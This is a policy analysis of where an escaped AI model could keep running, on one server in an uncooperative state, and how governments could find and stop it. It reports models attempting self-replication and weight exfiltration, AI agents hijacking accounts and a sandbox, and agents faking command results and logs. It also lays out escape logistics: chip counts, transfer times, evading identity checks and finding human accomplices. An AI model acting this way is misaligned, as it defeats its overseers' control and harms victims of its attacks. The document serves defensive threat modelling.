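Models may try to replicate even without an instruction to do so. Air and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which more than half of the models tested tried to replicate under operational pressure when they had access to a computer cluster. In a 2024 study, leading models sometimes tried to copy their weights to another server after reading that they would be replaced. These situations were staged, so they don't show how often a model would try this in ordinary use.

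Newer results make the planted weaknesses less important. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. Both OpenAI models took over a simulated company network, unaided, in every completed run. The network was hardened and had no deliberately planted way in, so the models did original security research to find one. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the Hugging Face attack, never succeeded on that network.

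The strongest models therefore no longer need targets as easy as Palisade's. A closed model would have to steal its own weights from its developer before it could run anywhere else, and the same skills might help it do that. But the institute's network had no active defenders either, a set-up error gave the models extra access at the start, and the testers had turned off the models' safeguards. Taking over a network also does not provide the chips to run a large model unless the network already has them.

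### Identity checks and stolen accounts

The obvious way for an escaped AI to get chips is to rent them from a cloud provider. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by an international group of experts, these providers' identity checks are an obstacle. An AI has no passport or bank account in its own name, so to get past a serious check it would have to forge documents, use a stolen identity, pay someone to sign up on its behalf, or trick someone into doing so.

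The Hugging Face agents ran into a mild version of this problem. They tried to open accounts on the site, and OpenAI says it has not observed any attempt that succeeded. They got in anyway because one agent found working credentials that someone had left exposed on the internet. They also didn't have to rent the Modal sandbox, because a customer had already rented it and had presumably passed whatever checks Modal makes. Even if identity checks stop an AI from becoming a customer, it can still hijack an existing customer's account or sandbox.

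Better hacking therefore makes identity checks less useful, and the December results suggest that hacking is improving fast. But it may not let an AI keep the computers it breaks into. The agents broke into the Modal sandbox on the morning of 9 July, and Hugging Face contacted Modal on the 13th. Those four days were long enough for an attack, but a refuge would need to last much longer. A customer paying for a server with expensive AI chips would probably notice fairly soon that it was doing somebody else's work, even if no victim complained.

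Fake identities might last longer. The agents in the British tests made fake profiles of people, which is a start but much easier than passing a document check. Using a human accomplice would be simpler still. Someone who was paid, deceived or just curious could rent a server in their own name and let the AI run on it.

Identity checks also work only if the operator, the company that runs the data centre or sells cloud service from it, does them. A bulletproof host like Zservers probably wouldn't. Ransomware groups can manage with ordinary servers, but a rogue AI would need AI chips. Whether such hosts could get enough of these chips, and whether their governments would let them rent the chips to a rogue AI, depends on the country.

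### One terabyte and eight chips

A copy would not need many chips. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) puts the weights of the largest leading open models at about one terabyte. They would fit in one server with eight chips that have 141 gigabytes of memory each, such as Nvidia's H200, with about 128 gigabytes to spare. A connection of one gigabit per second, which many offices have, can send the weights in about 2.2 hours.

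The table compares this with the model in Palisade's four-country test. That model has 27 billion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights, and the comparison assumes the usual two bytes for each.

| | Large open model | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the weights | About 1,000 GB | About 54 GB |
| Time to send at 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 7 minutes |
| Chips needed | Eight with 141 GB each | One with 80 GB |
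| Memory to spare | 128 GB | About 26 GB |

A server needs the spare memory to store the text the model is working on, and the amount of spare memory limits how many agents the server can run at once. The leading American companies don't publish the sizes of their models, which may be larger. But a model three times as large would still need only three such servers and take less than seven hours to send.

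A developer can slow down a theft by limiting how much data leaves its network. At 10 megabits per second, sending a terabyte would take more than nine days. That would give the developer time to notice, though perhaps not enough. According to METR, OpenAI's agents had been using unofficial message boards during training since May when an outage on 4 July triggered a security investigation.

Barnett estimates that a leading model may need 10,000 or even 100,000 chips to train. Eight chips are less than a thousandth of the smaller figure. A training cluster fills a large building, uses a lot of electricity and requires orders that chip makers remember, so a foreign government has a fair chance of finding it. A single server could be in a rented cabinet or the back room of an office. This is one reason Barnett wants governments to restrict training rather than try to police every machine that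 could run a dangerous model. Barnett's employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has long warned that advanced AI could wipe out humanity.

Barnett notes that the vast majority of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres. This makes chips easier to count, but it helps less with finding one escaped copy, which could be on one of thousands of servers doing similar work in the same building. Operators don't normally inspect what their customers run. Smuggled chips would be even harder to find, since they may not appear in any formal records.

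Investigators would probably have more luck looking for what the copy did. Hugging Face did not need to find OpenAI's servers to discover that somebody was attacking it. An escaped model on one server would also be much weaker than the group of agents in July, because OpenAI had the chips to run tens of thousands of them at once. To act on that scale, it would need many more servers, and therefore more money and accounts, any of which could expose it. A copy that stayed on one server and did very little might never be discovered, but it would also do less damage.

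Even after finding a copy, investigators could not easily tell whether it was the only one. Barnett argues that even if every copy of a dangerous model were gone, proving this to other governments could be infeasible. Investigators might learn from a seized server's logs where else the weights had been sent, but an AI that had controlled the server for weeks could have altered those logs. METR found that agents had faked command results in at least 96 of the transcripts it examined, although the fakes it found were only small tests.

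## What would keep an AI running in an uncooperative state

Suppose a copy of a leading AI model is running on an eight-chip server in a country that ignores foreign requests. Foreign police could not enter the building, just as they cannot enter the buildings that house Media Land's servers in Russia. But people in the host country would still have to pay for electricity and replace broken chips, knowingly or not. Who could make them stop depends on what their government knows.

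### What the host government knows

At first, the government would probably not know about the AI, because its server would look like thousands of others. The operator, the customer whose account the AI was using, the landlord and the local police could each shut it down, but none of them would have a reason to. A foreign investigator who traced the copy could contact the operator directly, as Hugging Face did with Modal in July. Many operators would disconnect a hacked server without consulting their government. The country is not a safe haven at this stage, because it has not refused any request.

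If the government finds out and does nothing, the server is in roughly the same position as Media Land's machines. The operator can still switch it off, so foreign governments can try to persuade or threaten the operator. The host government can also decide to act at any time.

If the government decides to protect the machine, the operator no longer decides whether it keeps running. Officials might order the company to keep the server on, or move it to a military base with its own guards and generators. Only that government, or a foreign state willing to act against it, could then stop the machine. It is doubtful, though, that the AI would still be rogue. If officials choose its tasks and can switch it off, it is a stolen model under their control, and other states can hold them responsible for what it does. If officials are wrong to think they have that control, they are protecting an AI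 that nobody controls.

### The operator's nationality

A government with no authority over a building may still have authority over the company that runs it. International law allows a state to regulate its own nationals abroad, including companies. The US government could not send police to Nairobi, but it could therefore order an American cloud company to cut off a customer there.

*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how many data centres have a hook like this. It catalogues 775 existing and planned projects in 123 countries outside the United States, representing about $360 billion of investment.

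| Who operates the data centre | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of AI projects | Share of AI investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American companies | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| Chinese companies | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| Companies from the host country | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| Companies from other countries | 12% | Negligible | 1% | 0% |
| No operator identified | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

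American companies run relatively few of the projects, but they run many of the most expensive ones. Another estimate puts 54 percent of the world's compute inside the United States. Richardson and colleagues add 48 percent of the remainder and calculate that the US government might have a legal claim over about 76 percent of the total.

These figures are rough. The researchers asked an AI search tool about each country and checked the results by hand, so the data cover only publicised projects. Chinese data centres are probably underrepresented. The researchers used investment as a stand-in for computing power and stopped collecting data in the third quarter of 2024, before much of the recent building. Some data centres have no operator listed because they were still being planned and had not announced one. Where the researchers identified an operator, American companies accounted for about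 three quarters of the investment, so the 48 percent figure may be too low.

For a single escaped copy, the number of data centres matters more than their value, because a small local data centre could host it as well as a billion-dollar one. American companies run 18 percent of the projects by number, and more than half have no identified operator. The dataset also isn't meant to count office server rooms.

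This leverage is also weakest where outsiders would need it most. American sanctions keep American companies almost entirely out of Iran and North Korea, and out of much of the Russian market. A data centre operator in those countries would probably be local or Chinese. Chinese companies were the only identified operators, by investment, in eight countries, and their foreign projects were mostly in Africa and South Asia. If an escaped AI turned up in a Chinese-run data centre in Zambia, a request from the Chinese government might achieve more than one from the American government.

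Even an American operator might be unable to obey an American order if the host government forbade it. Richardson and colleagues expect that the United States would have to negotiate such claims of authority with host countries. American authority over operators is therefore most useful where the host government is slow or indifferent rather than hostile, but a large cloud company there would probably shut down a rogue AI without an order.

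### Chips and spare parts

Russia makes no advanced AI chips, and sanctions have cut it off from Nvidia's. Its supercomputers run on outdated chips, according to a Reuters report translated in Charter97's *Санкции оставили Россию без передовых чипов для развития ИИ* (2026). In October 2026, CNews reported, a Russian government working group proposed allowing foreign AI hardware in critical infrastructure and state systems because no Russian equivalent exists.

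At least $108 million of Nvidia hardware has still reached Russia since February 2022, according to customs records examined by the Finnish broadcaster Yle and reported in TechSpot's *At least $108 million in Nvidia hardware has reached Russia* (2026). Some of it ended up in drones and missiles, so much of it may be unsuitable for running a large model. But an escaped AI might need only one eight-chip server. If such a server costs $400,000 in Russia and a tenth of the money was spent on them, it would have bought 27.

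The true total is probably higher. CNews' *Российский бизнес ищет новые каналы поставок GPU-серверов* (2026) reports that deliveries of AI servers through parallel import (without the manufacturer's consent), once in the thousands, have fallen sharply. Unless most of these servers were small, thousands of them would have cost far more than $108 million. Russian buyers are now looking at Chinese chips, and CNews' *Россия ищет замену Nvidia* (2026) compares the options. An AI written for Nvidia's chips would need adapting to run on Chinese ones, though a model good at programming might be able to do this itself.

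Figures for Iran and North Korea are even harder to find, but smuggling to China shows how much hardware can cross a border illegally. In March 2026, American prosecutors charged three people with illegally sending $2.5 billion worth of servers and AI technology to China, according to Sputnik's Chinese service (2026), a Russian state outlet. Sputnik also reports that in June the U.S. Commerce Department closed a possible loophole that had let advanced chips reach embargoed countries through third countries.

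A chip shortage makes it harder for Russia to compete in AI, but it would not prevent Russia from hosting one copy of a model. The shortage might make the copy easier to find, since owners would watch scarce servers more closely. It would also give the government more reason not to protect a foreign AI, because its own researchers couldn't use any server it gave to the AI.

Spare parts could be a bigger problem. The large open model described in the previous section needs roughly 1,000 gigabytes of memory, so it fits on eight chips but not on seven, which would provide only 987. One broken chip would stop the model unless somebody replaced the chip or the AI had already prepared a compressed version of itself, which might be less capable. A host with a stock of spares could keep the server running for years.

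### Chips that report where they are

The United States may soon require some way of showing where exported AI chips are. The Chip Security Act, which is meant to prevent smuggling, was one of three chip bills that Congress was considering adding to the annual defence bill in November 2026. It would allow a chip's location to be shown through inspections, written assurances from companies or signals ("pings") from the chip itself.

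Nvidia's industry association called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible" in March. But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia has not confirmed this.

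*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by a self-described non-expert, points out two weaknesses in the version of the bill that a House committee passed in March. Inspections need only be "periodic", so a smuggler might have time to move the chips before the inspectors arrive. The Commerce Department would also have up to a year after the bill became law to impose the first requirements. Chips already abroad would mostly escape a rule about exports, so covering most of the hardware could take years.

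The bill would do little against an escaped AI. A ping can show that a chip sold to Malaysia is now in Russia, but not what the chip is running, so a legally exported chip would pass every location check even if a rogue AI were running on it.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes chips that need regular permission from their provider to keep working. A chip would switch itself off if someone tampered with it or moved it to a forbidden country. Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang founded a company that supplies training data to AI developers.

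Unlike most of the measures in this section, a lock like this would work inside a building that foreign police could not enter. The paper says it would not be perfectly secure. Someone with the chip can take it apart, and an AI skilled at hacking might attack the software that controls the lock. Governments that distrust Washington would also have a strong reason to buy Chinese chips instead.

### Electricity, links, money and staff

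*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) lists what a rogue AI would need to operate worldwide: data centres, networks, robots, factories and power. It could survive in one place with only some of these. A copy on a single server doesn't need a factory until hardware breaks, or robots as long as people maintain the server.

An eight-chip server uses roughly 10 kilowatts of electricity, about as much as a handful of houses, and a small generator could run it through a power cut. President Putin has named a shortage of electricity as one of the obstacles to Russian AI, but that is a problem for large data centres.

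**Network links.** Without a connection, the model could keep running, but it could not attack anyone abroad, earn money or copy itself to another country. HavenCo depended on a single cable and a slow satellite link. A server in Moscow or Tehran would have many routes to the rest of the internet, and outsiders trying to isolate it would have to block them all. The host country's own network companies could cut it off much more easily.

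**Money.** At $3 an hour per chip, renting eight chips would cost about $17,000 a month. An AI might earn that, extort it or steal it. Hendrycks and colleagues note that North Korea has stolen billions of dollars through hacking and cryptocurrency theft, so theft on the necessary scale is clearly possible. Foreign governments can freeze accounts at cooperative exchanges, as the United States did with Polyanin's, but they can't freeze cash that a local accomplice hands to the landlord.

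A server needs staff to restart it after a crash, replace a failed power supply and let in deliveries. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper for the American research organisation RAND, describes a worst case in which an AI can survive without human maintainers. An AI on a rented server is far from being able to do that. Technicians can maintain the server without knowing what runs on it, but any of them could unplug it if they found out. Secrecy or an official order would therefore protect the server better than a locked door.

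### How the United States would try to stop an AI at home

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University paper (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), sets out six increasingly drastic steps for stopping an AI inside the United States and explains how each could fail. These steps would apply if the same server were in Virginia. The last column of the table extends them to an uncooperative state, which the paper doesn't cover.

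| Step | Who acts in the United States | Why it may fail there | In an uncooperative state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect and monitor | The model's developer or the company using it | The AI hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely | The developer can't monitor the copy directly |
| Disconnect it voluntarily and cancel its credentials | Developer, cloud provider | The AI has accounts that nobody knows about | Foreign companies can cancel only accounts on their own systems |
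| Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on other people's machines | This has already failed |
| Shut down the data centre | Operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time | A foreign court order works only if the operator has something to lose abroad |
| Force network companies to disconnect it | Network companies, internet exchanges, colocation centres | They must block every route, and the legal powers are untested or unsuitable | Foreign companies can block international routes, but the host controls local ones |
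| Cut off grid power | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power takes over, or the AI uses computers outside the country | The host has to order it |

Colgan and colleagues conclude that American officials could not lawfully cut an AI's power fast enough. They may not know where it is running. Even if they do, the data centre probably has its own backup power. In two recent events, backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. American law also has no procedure for urgently disconnecting a customer whose computers are harming people elsewhere. Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) points out that a court might eventually order the disconnection, but by then the AI could have copied itself to another site.

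An American emergency order from October 2026 lets a power distributor tell large customers, including data centres, to switch to backup power if the grid runs short (Combs, 2026, *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres*). This prevents blackouts but leaves the computers running.

Such a case might look ordinary. In the paper's example, a medium-sized company adapts a leading model for commercial hacking work and runs it on rented machines. Over several weeks, the AI breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals, and extracts payments disguised as consulting fees. It gives the company false logs, so the company's monitoring shows nothing wrong. The developer licensed the model to the company but does not control the machines.

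Colgan and colleagues chose this moderately dangerous case because officials might quickly disregard the legal obstacles in a national catastrophe. They also concede that cutting the power is unlikely to work if the AI can move faster than officials can find it and issue an order.

An uncooperative state might find some of this easier. In Russia or North Korea, a senior official who wanted a building disconnected would probably not wait for a court. The legal delays that worry Colgan and colleagues come from limits on government power, and many of the states that shelter hackers have fewer such limits. If such a state learned where an AI was and let it keep running, the most likely reason would be that the state did not want to stop it.

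### Would a promise to spare the host be credible?

Russian hackers have an understanding with the authorities, who leave them alone if they spare Russian targets. An AI could offer a host the same terms, and perhaps a share of the money. But the hackers' promise is credible mainly because they live in Russia. The police know where many of them are and, if they break the promise, can take their cars, cryptocurrency and freedom. Matveev, for example, was in Kaliningrad when officials lost patience with him, and he had to pay.

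A host would have that kind of hold over an AI only if it controlled every copy. Once a second copy was running in another country, threatening to switch off the first would be much less effective. Officials also could not easily check what the AI intended. METR found that some of the agents it studied had faked command results. A host that relied on the AI's own reports would be in the same position as the company in Colgan and colleagues' example.

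The host could make the AI's promise more reliable by keeping the server in a guarded room, limiting its network connection and checking everything the AI sent. But the host would then be relying on its own security measures rather than on the promise, and if it applied them properly, it would have captured the AI. Without proper precautions, the host would have little reason to believe the AI.

### Why a host might shut it down

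The main reason a state might refuse to shelter a rogue AI is that an AI outside anyone's control could harm its host as well. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state that loses control of its AI endangers all the others, including its rivals. Russia can expect a ransomware gang in St Petersburg to attack targets abroad rather than at home, because the gang's members have families and property in Russia. A rogue AI has neither, so it might attack a Russian bank too.

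A host government would also give up less by shutting down an AI than by surrendering a hacker. It would not have to hand over a citizen, change its constitution or explain anything to voters. It could switch off one server and announce that it had found nothing, which would avoid embarrassment. Russia acted against REvil when doing so required little sacrifice and might benefit its relations with the United States, and shutting down a foreign AI could require even less.

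### Why a host might keep it

A government might want a leading American model for itself. Russia can't buy the chips to train a comparable one, but it could run a stolen copy on only a few servers. North Korea already uses human hackers to steal cryptocurrency, and it might use an AI that is good at breaking into networks for the same purpose. Officials in either country could copy the weights before shutting the server down, and foreigners would have trouble proving that they had.

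Fear of losing control of the AI might not stop a state from running it. Hendrycks and colleagues recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warn that officials in an AI race might accept a double-digit percentage chance of disaster if they thought the alternative was defeat. They are discussing states racing to build more powerful AI, but a state that found a stray copy would face a similar temptation, and perhaps a stronger one if it were far behind.

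The government might also fail to realise it had lost control of the AI. An intelligence officer who had acquired a highly capable hacking system would be reluctant to tell superiors that it was ignoring instructions, especially if the money kept coming in. The AI could encourage the mistake by doing what its supposed owners asked while also pursuing other goals.

Or officials might not believe the warning. A request from Washington to switch off a server could look like an attempt to disable Russian computers or find out what Russia knows. The Americans would have to send evidence, which would reveal how they had traced the copy. In July 2021 the two governments publicly disagreed about whether Washington had sent Moscow any recent requests about ransomware.

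A host government has more to gain from a stronger model, but also more to fear. A weak model is hardly worth protecting, and a government that thought an AI could destroy it would have every reason to shut the AI down. A government is most likely to protect a model that is good enough to steal money or secrets but not obviously dangerous to its owner. Colgan and colleagues consider a similar middle range of capability the most plausible case for cutting an AI's power in the United States.

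### When there is no suspect to arrest

American prosecutors could wait for Vasinskyi to cross a border because an indictment doesn't expire quickly and people like to travel. They couldn't rely on this with an AI, because the server it runs on stays where it is. The AI might send copies abroad, but it would lose nothing by leaving the original in the country sheltering it.

Investigators could still go after the people who help the AI. An operator's director, a supplier of smuggled chips or an accomplice who rents the server can be indicted under seal and arrested on holiday abroad. The risk of arrest would discourage some helpers, but it would not directly stop the AI and would do little to deter technicians who don't know what they are maintaining.

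Waiting is also riskier with an AI than with a hacker in Russia, because the AI could make more copies of itself within days. Gruetzemacher describes a short period after an escape, before a capable AI has spread, when it still depends on machines that investigators can identify. Outsiders would have to act in that period, whereas police spent months or years on most of the arrests described earlier.

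Time would partly favor defenders. Unless an escaped copy found enough chips to train a successor, it would stay roughly as capable as it was on the day it left, while defenders gained access to newer models. GPT-5.6 Sol helped attack Hugging Face in July 2026, and by December newer models could take over a test network that Sol had never beaten. A copy that hid for two years might find that its methods no longer worked. Companies can make those methods fail sooner by fixing the flaws the copy uses and cancelling any of its accounts they discover.

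### Diplomacy and inspection

The simplest way to get a server switched off is to ask the country hosting it. This is easier when the two governments already have a channel for such requests, but the American-Russian working group on cybercrime has not met since the invasion of Ukraine. Vermeer argues that countries should make arrangements before a crisis, because acting alone at short notice would be risky and probably insufficient.

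If governments agreed to restrict dangerous AI and a few states refused inspections, Barnett suggests that diplomatic or economic pressure, or the threat of force, might be enough to manage them. But the agreement might become unworkable if those states had enough untracked chips. Some states might stockpile chips before the rules took effect, and even cooperative ones might not want foreigners inspecting their military data centres.

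Barnett cites the precedent of the START nuclear arms treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections despite deep mistrust. Inspectors could also look for hidden data centres with satellite images, electricity data and sales records, without entering every building.

The comparison with arms control is less encouraging for escaped copies of an AI than for a ban on training. A state that hides a few missiles usually gains little, and a few holdout countries might pose little threat to a training ban, but those countries could still shelter an escaped AI.

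### Sanctions and cutting links

Sanctions might make the operator reconsider, particularly if it has customers or bank accounts abroad, but they usually take months to prepare and longer to have an effect. The sharp fall in AI servers reaching Russia suggests that supply restrictions can eventually make replacement servers scarcer, although CNews gives no proof that sanctions alone caused the fall. Sanctions would work better against a host planning to keep an AI for years than against one running a copy that had recently escaped.

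Cutting the country's internet links would be faster. Foreign network companies could refuse traffic from the operator or, in an extreme case, from the whole country. Blocking the whole country would also cut off businesses, journalists and hospitals, and a single remaining route through a neighbour or a satellite might be enough to keep the AI connected.

Vermeer examined the more extreme idea of shutting down the global internet. One method would be to disable the domain name system, which turns website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run its central servers, and nine are based in the United States, so the US government might be able to take control of it. But other computers keep copies of the directory, and a capable AI could store the numerical addresses it needed. A second method would be to make the biggest network companies withdraw the routes that carry traffic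 between networks, but this would require control of many companies outside the United States. Physically disconnecting everything would involve more than a thousand exchange points and hundreds of undersea cables. Even if one of these methods worked, it would only contain the AI, and people would have to remove it without using the internet.

### Sabotage

Government hackers could try to delete the copy, as Australia's did with the Medibank data on Zservers' machines. This is probably the best option against a host state that knows about the AI and won't act, because it needs no troops and the state can pretend nothing happened. But the hackers would have to find the right machine and break into it, possibly against an AI that is better at computer security than they are. If the AI noticed them, it might copy itself elsewhere.

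Vermeer also considers using two kinds of specialised AI program: one that would spread across computers and use up their processing power, leaving less for the rogue AI, and one that would find the rogue AI and delete it. Both ideas are speculative, and Vermeer warns that people could lose control of these programs too.

Hendrycks and colleagues base their whole strategy on sabotage. They expect that if one state tried to build an AI powerful enough to dominate the others, its rivals would disable the project. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Rivals would begin with spying, then secretly corrupt the AI's training, then openly launch cyberattacks on cooling or power systems. Hendrycks and colleagues think missile strikes on data centres, one of the most extreme options, would probably be unnecessary. The threat of sabotage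 would give states a reason to avoid starting such projects and to accept inspections.

The argument for deterrence is strongest for a giant training cluster, which takes years to bury underground, and weaker for a single server. Deterrence also works on governments that are deciding whether to take a risk, so a host that doesn't know the AI is there can't be deterred from sheltering it. By the time the host finds out, the AI has already escaped. Deterrence could still matter if the host then had to choose between shutting the server down and protecting it.

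### Force

In October 2026, Ukrainian drones struck data centres belonging to Sber, Russia's largest bank, and the internet company Yandex, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia’s AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026). The strikes show that a border doesn't protect a data centre from a state willing to use force. But Ukraine was already at war with Russia. A country at peace with Russia would risk war with a nuclear power to destroy what might be a single server, and it might have the location wrong.

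Barnett accepts that governments might need force in extreme cases, but worries that leaders would be unwilling to commit to it, so the threat would deter nobody. Gruetzemacher notes that dealing with an AI established in several countries would require governments to either coordinate or violate other states' sovereignty. After an attack, investigators would also have to look for dormant copies, since any they missed could start again when the emergency measures ended.

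The most destructive option Vermeer assessed is to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics below. Covering the mainland United States with a strong pulse would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land about 150. Nobody knows how much equipment would fail, since ordinary building materials weaken the pulse, and other nuclear powers could mistake the explosions for the start of a war. Vermeer thinks this is probably not a viable option even against an AI that has spread around the world. If the authorities know which data centre an AI is in, they would do better to cut the power there, but if the data centre is in an uncooperative state, only that state could do so without an attack.
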